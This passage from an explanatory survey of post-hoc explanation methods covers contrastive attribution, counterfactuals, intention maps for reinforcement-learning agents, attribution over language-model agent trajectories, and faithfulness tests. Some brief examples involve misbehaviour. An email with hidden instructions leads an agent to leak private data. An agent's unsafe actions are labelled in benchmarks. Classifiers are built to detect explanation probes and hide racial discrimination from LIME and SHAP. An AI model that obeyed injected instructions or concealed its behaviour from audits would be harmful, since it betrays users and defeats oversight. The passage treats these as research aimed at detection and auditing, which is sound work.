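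Yin and Neubig adapted three methods. One erases each input word in turn and measures how much the predicted word's lead over the foil shrinks. The other two take the gradient of that lead. They tested these methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself", so an explanation of that choice should highlight "teenagers". Over twelve kinds of sentence pair, the contrastive versions generally matched the grammatical evidence better than the ordinary ones, which did not always match it better than random numbers did. The test rests on the assumption that a model relies on the same evidence as a grammarian, which is reasonable for simple agreement but not guaranteed.

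Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient-based explanations, and 65.6% with contrastive ones. With erasure, they were right 63.1% of the time with ordinary explanations and 64.6% with contrastive ones. Yin and Neubig report that the gains from contrast are statistically significant after adjusting for differences between students and word pairs, but each gain amounts to about a dozen extra correct answers in 800. Contrast had a much larger effect on the students' opinions, as they rated 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful and 64.9% of the contrastive ones. At least for erasure, contrast seems to have made the explanations a lot more convincing but only slightly more informative.

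Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to models' mistakes on standard benchmarks. They collected failures by small Qwen3 models in instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks, where the input averaged more than 12,000 tokens. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a foil token that would have put the model back on a correct path. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the gap between the two tokens' scores back to the input, dividing it among the parts of each layer along the way.

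The main obstacle was finding a foil. Tan and colleagues found a usable pair of tokens for only 17% of the agent failures, about 20% of the instruction-following and coding failures, and 41% of the mathematical ones. For about two-thirds of the agent and instruction-following failures, they could not find a replacement token that fixed the answer. Many errors apparently have no good single-token foil, and they suggest comparing whole phrases or steps instead.

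When there was a usable pair, the attributions were often informative. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after a few words. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the prompt had not counted against this choice, as it had in a larger model. On three of the four benchmarks, attributions to the input explained most usable cases, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained even when the researchers traced the attributions through the layers.

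A separate test supports the method. In 60 failures, the researchers masked the input tokens with the highest attributions until the wrong token no longer ranked first. This always worked and took fewer than two masked tokens on average, which is good evidence that the errors depended on those tokens. People's interpretations of the attributions are less certain. Two annotators sorted 18 instruction-following failures into three patterns, such as too little weight on relevant words, and at first agreed on only 39% of them. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83% of a set of coding failures.

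Tan and colleagues also tried three other foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most stayed the same. In the barking example, by contrast, a new foil changed the most important word. This is probably because "crying" and "walking" differ from "barking" in different ways, whereas Tan and colleagues' foils were all alternatives to the same mistake.

### The nearest case with a different decision

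Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people affected by automated decisions a counterfactual explanation, meaning a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. It could help them understand the decision, contest it or get a different one in future. To find one, they search for an input x′ that makes this quantity small:

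λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f is the model, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is large if x′ produces some other output, and the second term, d, is the distance between x′ and x. The search increases the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′, so it finds an input that gives the wanted result and differs as little as possible from x.

The answer depends on how we measure distance. It isn't obvious whether $1,000 of income is a bigger change than one late payment. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, so a change counts as large if it is large compared with the usual differences between people.

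The loan system's inputs are yes-or-no facts, so we can measure distance by counting the marks removed. Removing the late payment leads to approval, and removing the high debt leads to referral. Both outcomes are one mark away, so our applicant has to name a foil before the method can give a single answer. These answers avoid the problem of the missing third action because they come from running the whole system, including the step that compares all three scores.

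*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues on related grounds that counterfactuals often explain decisions better than importance weights such as SHAP's. An input can have a large weight for a score without affecting the decision. For example, the applicant's brother has a referral score of 0.5. With an all-zeros baseline, his short history gets the entire attribution of 0.1 and his late payment gets 0. But the system would still refer him, by 0.4 to 0.3, if his history were longer, and would approve him if he had no late payment. A contrastive attribution solves only part of the problem. For "refer rather than approve", late payment gets 0.3, but short history still gets 0.1 even though it doesn't affect the decision.

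The same paper defines an explanation as a set of inputs where changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. For our applicant, late payment alone is one such set and high debt alone is another, while short history is not in any.

Counterfactuals can be ambiguous when an input can take more than two values. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) illustrates this with a toy system that picks an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. If the day is freezing and the friend likes reading, it picks the cinema. It would have picked the beach on a hot day, but still the cinema on a mild one. "If it had been hot, the choice would have been different" is therefore true, but replacing "hot" with "not freezing" makes the statement unreliable.

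They prove that no method can always give an answer, mention only features of the actual case, and guarantee that any change to those features would alter the decision. They also find that nearly all existing methods guarantee only that one particular change would alter it. For example, if an applicant is told that she would have got the loan with an income of $35,000, she can't tell from that alone whether she would have got it with $40,000.

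### Forcing the alternative and planning again

The applicant might instead ask what would have happened if the system had referred her, with her file unchanged. In automated planning, a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *Explainable Planning* (2017) proposed answering "why this action rather than that one?" by putting the user's suggested action into the plan, planning again from there, and comparing the two results.

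*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) develops this into a general procedure, in which each question becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem. Suppose a warehouse robot's plan is to collect parcel A and then parcel B, which takes 40 minutes. A user asks why it doesn't collect B first. The software adds the constraint "B before A" and runs the planner again. If the new plan takes 55 minutes, the answer is that the user's order takes 15 minutes longer. If the planner shows that no plan satisfies the constraint, the answer is that the order is impossible. The user can then add another constraint.

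Many planners stop at the first acceptable plan, so forcing the planner to use the alternative action sometimes produces a better plan than the original. The user then has an improved plan, but no justification for the original one.

The method needs an explicit model of the task that specifies the available actions, when each is possible, what it changes and what resources it uses. A planner of this kind already has one, because it can't search without it. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a prototype that works with any planner and task that follow version 2.1 of PDDL, a standard language for such models. The prototype uses the user's own planner and model, because users in safety-critical work would not accept an explanation based on different ones.

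The loan system has no model of its task, so overwriting its output with "refer" wouldn't give us a second outcome to compare with the refusal. The lender could build a model of its reviewers and borrowers, but any answer would then depend on the quality of that model, just as the robot's 15-minute figure depends on correct travel times.

### Whether the system weighed the alternative

All these methods run or analyse the system again, so their answers concern how it would behave. They don't show that the system weighed the alternative when it made the decision. Suppose another lender replaces the three formulas with a list of rules that its program reads in order:

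- refuse anyone with a late payment and high debt
- refer anyone else with a late payment
- approve everyone else

This program makes the same decision as the original for all eight kinds of applicant, so every counterfactual about the decision is the same too. But when it refuses our applicant, it stops at the first rule and never reaches referral or approval. Similarly, a planner may have found its original plan without examining the one the user asks about, in which case replanning builds the alternative for the first time.

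Language models are a less clear case. They compute a score for every token at each step, so the foil had a score when the model made its mistake. But so did tens of thousands of other tokens, so a low score is weak evidence that the foil was a serious candidate. If the failing model's ten highest-ranked tokens included no suitable foil, Tan and colleagues looked for one in a stronger model's top ten, and if that failed, they chose one by hand. Showing which alternatives a system was choosing between requires data recorded when it chose.

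## How are the actions of agents explained over many steps?

The loan system makes one decision about an applicant, but an agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A taxi that drives away from its passenger's destination looks broken until we learn that it hasn't picked the passenger up yet. A list of inputs doesn't explain the taxi's direction, because the reason for it lies several moves ahead. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations are based on intentions.

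### Policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training looks for the policy that collects the most total reward. Later rewards usually count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

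Many training methods estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it corrects the entry for the action just taken:

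new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × highest Q-value in the next state)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values instead.

Unlike the loan scores, a Q-value explicitly estimates future rewards. But it combines them all into one number, and "this action had the highest Q-value" is true of every action taken by an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

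### Saliency maps for game-playing agents

Some early explanations of these agents used saliency maps, a technique from image classification. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small patch of the game screen at a time and measured how much the agent's output changed. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. The maps highlighted the area around the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent had learned this strategy.

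Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested such readings in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, using versions of the games whose state they could edit directly. If the agent aims for tunnels, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it is moved. They mirrored the wall so that the tunnel appeared on the other side, but the saliency pattern did not follow it. They concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but don't confirm them. They also reviewed other researchers' use of the maps and found that many of the resulting explanations were subjective or impossible to refute.

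Even a map that passed this test would not explain why the taxi turned. Yau and colleagues point out that such methods highlight which parts of the current environment drive an action, but not what the agent expects the action to achieve.

### Splitting the reward into kinds

Designers often build a reward out of several parts. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed keeping the parts separate. For each action, the agent learns one Q-value per part, and it chooses the action whose Q-values have the highest sum.

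Suppose another lender trains an agent to handle applications, with rewards for interest and penalties for bad debts and for the time of the person who reviews a referral. For our applicant, the agent's Q-values for two of its actions are:

| Action | Interest | Bad debts | Reviewer's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| refer | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The agent refuses her, and refusal scores 0.2 higher than referral, as it did in the original system. The total of −0.2 could also describe an applicant who was almost certain to default, but the separate columns show that the agent expects the interest from referring her to exceed the likely losses. Referral scores below refusal only because of the reviewer's time, and she could reasonably object to being refused for that reason.

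The lender has to divide the reward into parts before training, because nobody can recover three numbers from their sum. The explanation is only as detailed as that division. It shows which kinds of reward the agent expects, but not which events would produce them. For example, it doesn't show whether the agent expects the bad debts next month or in five years.

### Two futures behind one number

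Yau and colleagues want to explain an agent's action by the future states that went into its estimate for that action. They argue that nobody can recover these states from the Q-values of an ordinary agent. Their proof uses a very small decision process with no randomness or discounting.

The agent begins at a start state, where it can go up or down. Going up leads to an upper state and going down to a lower one, with no reward for either move. It then chooses up or down once more, collects a reward, and the episode ends:

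| Where the agent is | Reward for going up | Reward for going down |
|---|---|---|
| upper state | 2 | 1 |
| lower state | 1 | 2 |

Whether an agent first goes up or down, the best it can do next is to go the same way again and collect 2. Both actions therefore have a Q-value of 2 at the start, and two different policies are optimal. Someone who sees only that the start state is worth 2 can't tell whether the agent was heading for the top or the bottom. This ambiguity underlies their first theorem, which holds that a post-hoc interpretation is impossible in any decision process with more than one optimal policy. They add that the example rules out training a separate model to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

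Their remedy is to store more during training. Alongside the Q-values, the agent learns what they call a belief map, H, for each pair of state and action. This map is itself a table, and its entries estimate how often the agent will later visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The update copies the one for Q-values:

new H(s, a) = (1 − α) × old H(s, a) + α × (one visit to (s, a) + γ × H for the best action in the next state)

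The "best action" here is the one with the highest Q-value, so both tables always learn from the same imagined continuation.

In the small example, the finished map for going up contains one visit to "start, up" and one to "upper state, up". The map for going down contains one visit to "start, down" and one to "lower state, down". If we multiply each visit by its reward and add the results, both maps give 0 + 2 = 2. The two actions therefore have the same Q-value, but their maps show that they lead to different futures.

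A second theorem guarantees this match between map and Q-value throughout training if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. The proof is by induction. The match holds at the start because both tables are zero. Each update then mixes the old entry with new experience in the same proportions in both tables, so multiplying the new map by the rewards gives exactly the new Q-value.

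We can check this with a learning rate of 0.5. In the first episode, the agent goes up twice and gets a reward of 2 for the second move. The Q-value for the first move stays at 0 because the upper state's Q-values are still 0. The map for the first move gains half a visit to "start, up", which has no reward. The Q-value for the second move rises from 0 to 1, and its map now contains half a visit to "upper state, up", which is also worth 1 because each visit has a reward of 2. In the next episode, the agent goes up from the start again, and the Q-value for that move rises to half of 1, or 0.5. Its map now contains three-quarters of a visit to "start, up", worth 0, and a quarter of a visit to "upper state, up", worth 0.5.

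The theorem ties the map to the agent's own estimates, even when those estimates are wrong. Yau and colleagues show why this is useful with two blackjack agents, one well trained and one trained on a small, fixed set of stored experience. The poorly trained agent stops taking cards too early. Its map shows that it overestimates its chance of going bust if it takes another card. A low Q-value alone wouldn't show whether the agent expected to go bust or to lose to the dealer.

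In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions at one point showed two distinct routes that were equally good. This is the ambiguity of the first theorem in a less artificial setting. At another point, the map for the second-best action showed the car stuck in place.

Belief maps quickly become large. For a pole-balancing task that the researchers simplified to 162 states and two actions, a Q-table needs 324 entries, while the belief maps need 324 entries for each of those, or about 105,000. Neural networks can approximate the maps, but they start from random numbers, so the proof by induction fails at its first step. The researchers report that the approximations still work well in practice, but warn that without the proof's guarantee, a map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

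### How far the theorem reaches

Whether an investigator can tell which different futures follow from two actions depends on what information she has. Yau and colleagues describe this as impossible in this example, but she can do it with the agent's whole Q-table and an accurate model of the environment. The model shows that going up leads to the upper state. The table gives Q-values of 2 for up and 1 for down in that state, so the agent would go up again. She can trace the other branch in the same way.

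The tie at the start remains, because the table doesn't show which action the agent would pick. Once the agent has moved, though, she no longer has to guess. In a longer process with more ties, she would have to guess again unless she also knew how the agent breaks them.

She still can't recover the training experience that the agent's estimates summarise. A belief map shows that experience, while her simulation shows what would happen in the environment as it is. For the poorly trained blackjack agent, a simulation with the correct odds would show that taking a card is safer than its estimates imply, but not that the agent stopped because of an exaggerated risk of going bust. The theorem therefore rules out reading the expectations behind a Q-value from the Q-value itself, but it doesn't rule out post-hoc predictions of where an agent is heading.

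An investigator may have only recordings of what the agent did. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) use such recordings to build a graph of the agent's habits. They describe each state with simple predicates, then count how often the agent takes each action in each state and which states follow. A person can then propose a goal, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and use the graph to calculate how strongly the agent's behaviour points towards that goal at each moment.

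This method avoids the theorem because the candidate futures come from the observer and not from a Q-value. But this also means it can only confirm goals that somebody has proposed. The workflow partly compensates by identifying stretches of behaviour that no proposed goal explains, so that the observer can try other goals. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to an opaque agent may not be strictly correct, but defend it as practical.

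### Diagnosing a language-model agent's run

An agent built on a language model works through text and has no Q-table to inspect. It reads a request, writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a flight database, reads the result and continues. The full sequence is called a trajectory. A developer can examine it for faults or ask which earlier part led to a particular action.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that diagnosing faults from the trajectory works better for agents than attribution does. They ran one agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks and another on 33 tasks of finding information on the web. GPT-5 then read each trajectory, without access to the outcome, and flagged six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task.

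On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it, which the paper's abstract describes as a 49% reduction in the probability of success.

These percentages correspond to small numbers of runs, 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper's table of results lists 22 failures and 28 successes. They also don't establish that confusion about the state caused the failures, since harder tasks could cause both. Incorrect use of tools, another kind of fault, was more common in successful runs than in failed ones. The web tasks add little evidence because only two of those runs succeeded.

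The benchmark determined whether a run had succeeded, but GPT-5's judgement was the only label for whether a flag was correct. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces subjectivity.

Their comparison with attribution is weaker than it sounds, because they never applied attribution to the steps of a run. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict success from the six flags, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked failure to follow the user's intent first and state tracking second, but these scores describe the regression, not the agent. The researchers rightly say that such scores can't show where a particular run went wrong, but the experiment doesn't show that attribution applied to the run's steps would also fail to do so.

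### Tracing one action back through the history

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains an agent's action by scoring each component of the history before it, where a component is a single message, tool result or piece of reasoning. The method reveals the history to the model one component at a time and measures the probability the model gives to the chosen action after each one. A component that sharply raises this probability gets a high score.

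The next step is to find the sentences that matter most within the high-scoring components. A sentence scores well if deleting it makes the action less probable, and also if the sentence alone makes the action nearly as probable as the full history does. The score adds these two measurements, which correspond roughly to necessity and sufficiency.

In one case, the system prompt tells a financial assistant to be extremely frugal. A user reports that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, helped earn $800. The assistant later recommends a $1,000 chair. The method scores the user's report about the laptop highest, and within that report, the sentence about the $800. In another case, an email contains hidden instructions to leak private data, and the method picks out those instructions. Neither action produces an error message, so a tool that only searches for errors would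 find nothing to explain.

The evidence for the method is thin. The researchers constructed eight trajectories with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five had marked counted as correct. The method's top sentence was correct 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for deleting each sentence in turn. However, this tests only the choice of sentences within components the method had already selected, and the researchers give no such figure for the choice of components. The unanimity rule also favours obvious sentences. The annotators read the text without observing the model, so a high score shows that the method's choices match people's expectations. A method that correctly identified a sentence nobody suspected would have been marked wrong.

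Another drawback of scoring components in the order in which they appear is that the scores depend on that order. Suppose, in the loan formula, that the applicant's late payment appears first and her high debt second. The late payment leaves the refusal score at 0.1, and the debt then raises it to 0.7, so the debt gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the late payment would get it. SHAP averages over all such orders, while this method uses only the one that occurred. Deleting each component separately from the full history would give each a score of 0.6.

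Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, compared adding components in order with removing them one at a time. Their benchmark contains 1,351 trajectories, each with one component labelled as the root cause of an action. Over nearly all of these, the labelled component came first in 36.9% of cases when they added components, and in 53.7% when they removed them. The averages hide large differences, shown here as the percentage of cases in which the labelled component ranked first:

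| Behaviour to explain | Adding: cause just before | Adding: cause further back | Removing: cause just before | Removing: cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doing the user's task | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 12.0 |
| unsafe action | 41.3 | 30.1 | 85.2 | 36.8 |
| refusal on safety grounds | 18.0 | 12.7 | 94.6 | 44.6 |

The perfect scores mean little, because in those cases almost nothing except the user's request came before the action. In other cases, removal works well when the labelled cause immediately precedes the action, but much less well when other steps come between them. Repetition is a likely reason, since deleting the user's original request changes little if the agent has already restated it in its own reasoning.

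Language models produced the labels in this benchmark. A program checked that each label was formally valid, another language model reviewed its content, and a model annotated again where labels failed. The paper's list of contributions also mentions human review, but the validation procedure it describes doesn't include any. Chen and colleagues concede that some trajectories may have other plausible explanations. The problem is worse because the benchmark requires exactly one root cause. An annotator labelling our applicant's refusal would have to choose between the late payment and the high debt, and a method that chose the other would be marked wrong.

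### One action, several questions

If a customer-service agent cancels a flight reservation, an auditor might ask which policy allowed the cancellation, or where the agent got the reservation number. The answers are in different parts of the history, and neither is the single root cause. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input. Its benchmark has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy an action was based on, where a value in it came from, how an earlier failure led to it, and what led to an unsafe action.

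Their method adapts the contrastive approach that Yin and Neubig applied to single words. It compares the agent's action with an alternative that leaves out whatever the auditor is asking about. For the reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. A small language model reads the history and chooses between the two, and the gradient of its preference shows which words matter most to the choice. The method gives extra weight to words related to the question. It combines the rankings of three such models, and when their top choices differ, a fourth model picks from the leading candidates.

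On 1,041 test questions, this system found the labelled source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the six models that the researchers asked directly, managed 60.4%. The lead depends on the mix of questions:

| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy did the action rest on? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
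| How did an earlier failure lead to this? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What lay behind this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Most of the system's mistakes about values occur because two steps contain the right information and the gradient can't represent which came first. In one trajectory, a ZIP code first appeared in a tool result at step 12 and the agent used it again at step 17. The system named step 17 instead of step 12.

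GPT-5.6 drafted the correct answers, and people experienced with agent systems reviewed them. Two reviewers both checked 109 of the cases and agreed on 97.2% of them. Across the whole benchmark, however, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the answers because another source was also plausible, and the reviewers then chose one by discussion. This is more careful than having another model check the answers, but the flagged cases show that "the source" of an action is often decided by convention.

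The system never runs the agent whose action it explains. In most of the tests, that agent used GPT-4.1, whose internals outsiders cannot access. For a smaller set of trajectories, the agent used Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers had full access to and could use to trace its own actions. Two Granite models ranked the labelled sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did, even though they were much worse at reproducing Qwen3.5-9B's actions.

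This result makes sense if the labels record where the information in an action appears in the text, since another model can trace that without resembling the agent. It would be strange if they recorded what caused Qwen3.5-9B to act. Liu and colleagues describe their task as locating this information and distinguish it from finding causes inside the acting model. Such labels are enough for an auditor who wants to know where a reservation number came from. To find out whether the cancellation policy influenced the agent at all, she would have to change the policy and run the agent again.

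## Do post-hoc explanations describe the system correctly?

Researchers can test an explanation method by changing the system and checking whether the explanation changes too. If our lender cuts the 0.6 in its refusal formula to 0.06, SHAP's figures for late payment and high debt, measured from an all-zeros baseline, should each fall from 0.3 to 0.03. A method that still gives 0.3 isn't measuring the formula.

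### Scrambling the network

Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to saliency maps in 2018. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each replacement, they drew the saliency map again and compared it with the original. In another test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network could get right only by memorising them. They then checked whether the saliency maps from these networks differed from those of normally trained ones.

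Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network to find the regions that matter for a class. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps looked nearly the same even after the researchers randomised the network's higher layers. This method discards negative values as it computes the gradient, which makes its maps cleaner. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a classifier.

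People are unlikely to catch this fault by looking at the maps, because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird". Passing the test is weak evidence, however, because it shows only that a method responds to the weights. A program that turned the weights into a pattern of coloured dots would also pass.

In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Oh defends these methods but concedes that researchers have found limitations in every type. Oh cites a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, in which many popular methods failed to give stable explanations, and a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which argues that explanations may not expose a spurious correlation that nobody knew about beforehand. The 2022 argument makes the husky experiment with LIME a little less reassuring, because people can easily recognise snow once a picture highlights it but might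 miss a less familiar cue.

### Methods that disagree

In the loan example, the methods gave the late payment scores ranging from 0 to 0.6 for the same applicant and formula. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and turned the answers into measures, such as how many of the top few inputs two methods share, and whether both methods give those inputs the same order and sign. They compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. When asked how they would settle such conflicts, many data scientists relied on ad hoc rules, such as going with a favourite method.

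The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each can be accurate for its own neighbourhood of inputs. But a lender that has to state its principal reasons could run six methods and report the least embarrassing result, and the applicant would have no way of knowing.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, also objects that nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations, even when the output stays the same. Leonelli treats this instability as an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one. But explanations can also change abruptly because the system's response to its inputs does. For example, an applicant with no marks and an applicant with only a late payment both have a refusal score of 0.1. The slope for high debt is 0 for the first applicant and 0.6 for the second, and both figures are exact. A smoother explanation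 would be easier to defend to the two applicants but less faithful to the formula.

### Explanations designed to mislead

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered cases, many of which look nothing like real ones. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built classifiers that combined two decision rules, one using only a sensitive attribute, such as race, and the other using only harmless inputs. A detector trained to tell real records from altered ones determined which rule applied. The classifiers therefore used the discriminatory rule on real people, but mostly used the harmless rule on the altered cases from LIME and SHAP.

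The researchers tried this on three datasets, including COMPAS, a set of records about American defendants often used in research on predicting reoffending. The explanations mostly emphasised the harmless inputs, although the decisions about real people depended on race alone.

The loan system shows why altered cases give a developer so much freedom. Suppose every real applicant has either all three marks or none. The other six kinds of applicant then exist only in an explanation method's calculations. If the lender replaces its refusal formula with 0.1 + 0.6 × S, every real applicant gets the same refusal score as before, 0.7 or 0.1. But SHAP, with an all-zeros baseline, now assigns 0.6 to the short history and nothing to the late payment or the debt. SHAP is accurate about both formulas, but the lender has changed the printed reason by changing how its formula treats combinations of marks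 that no real applicant has.

Günther and colleagues prove a version of this for two inputs that always have the same value in the data. They also cite 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues on developing a model together with explanations that always look harmless, and note that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

### What an attribution reveals about nearby cases

These tricks require an intent to deceive, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found a problem that affects honest developers too. People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed, such as whether a higher credit score would help an applicant or whether a medical classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that many attributions are unreliable for such predictions.

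The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

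A model with a single input is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a lender calculates the refusal score from the amount of debt alone. An applicant owes $10,000, and the baseline is no debt. Here are two models the lender might be using:

| Debt | Refusal score, model A | Refusal score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $8,000 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| $9,000 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| $10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

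Debt is the only input, so a complete method has to attribute the whole difference of 0.3 to it under either model. But repaying $1,000 would lower her refusal score to 0.37 under model A and raise it to 0.45 under model B, so she can't tell from the attribution whether repaying would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models always exist under mild conditions. For any behaviour near the applicant's actual value and any number as the attribution, some model has both. To construct it, they fix the model's behaviour near the applicant and change its outputs further away, where the baseline lies, until the attribution equals the chosen number. This requires a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of possible models rich enough to include those changes, which neural networks of ordinary size are.

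The theorem then treats the user as someone running a statistical test. Suppose she has to decide, from the attribution alone, whether the score rises or falls with debt near her own value. Let specificity be the chance that she correctly keeps the hypothesis "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity the chance that she correctly rejects it when the score actually falls. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit each hypothesis. The theorem states:

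specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which meets this limit. No rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a better result.

This failure is more serious than the one in Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, because it can occur in the neighbourhood the user asked about. Plain gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input, which SHAP and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to do.

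The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the loan system, whose inputs are yes-or-no, but SHAP fails there in the same way. The second lender's rule, which adds 0.3 for each of the two marks, gives our applicant the same SHAP values as the original formula. Yet clearing her debt would leave her refusal score at 0.4 under the second rule and 0.1 under the original. Both rules would then refer her, because referral scores 0.5, but the margin would be 0.1 under the second rule and 0.4 under the original.

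An attribution of zero can mislead too. The applicant's brother, who paid late but has little debt, has a refusal score of 0.1, so SHAP with an all-zeros baseline gives each of his inputs 0 for refusal. Taking on a high debt would raise his score to 0.7, though he might conclude from the zero that debt doesn't matter for him. Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) made a similar inference in a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, where they took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Their conclusion may be true, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that the Shapley values could not guarantee it.

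### Testing trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that attributions work well on the networks people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data, including credit approvals, and three of images. For each dataset they explained 20 test cases. They measured an input's true effect by moving it up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recording the model's output. Then they checked whether the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output, and whether they identified the inputs to which the output was unusually sensitive.

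SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks, but not all. On images, every method was close to chance, but each input in those tests was a single pixel, and few people use a saliency map to find out what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. The tabular results are more relevant to someone like our applicant, who may want to know what would happen if their debt were somewhat smaller.

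Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead running the model repeatedly and observing its output. Suppose ten pixels contain a watermark, and the output can't change faster than the inputs do. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The test never reports a sensitivity that isn't there, and it detects a real one more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For a yes-or-no question about one applicant's debt, one extra run is enough.

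The proof of the theorem needs only models with a few straight pieces, like model B above. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) therefore understates the result when it calls the theorem unsurprising on the grounds that nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. The paper also shows that attribution to individual inputs fails for even simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring the whole group. In the loan example, a score of 0.6 for "late payment and high debt together" would distinguish the original formula from the rule that adds 0.3 for each.

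### How much an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation reveals anything about a system that its user did not already know. They start with the set of all functions the system might be computing, given what the user knows about it. Seeing the output for one applicant narrows this set to the functions that give her that output. Seeing the explanation may narrow it further, to those that would also produce that explanation.

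Günther and colleagues call an explanation trivial if it rules out nothing. An invented reason is trivial because the lender could have given the same reason no matter what the system computed. Repeating the output as its own explanation is also trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful, so faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful.

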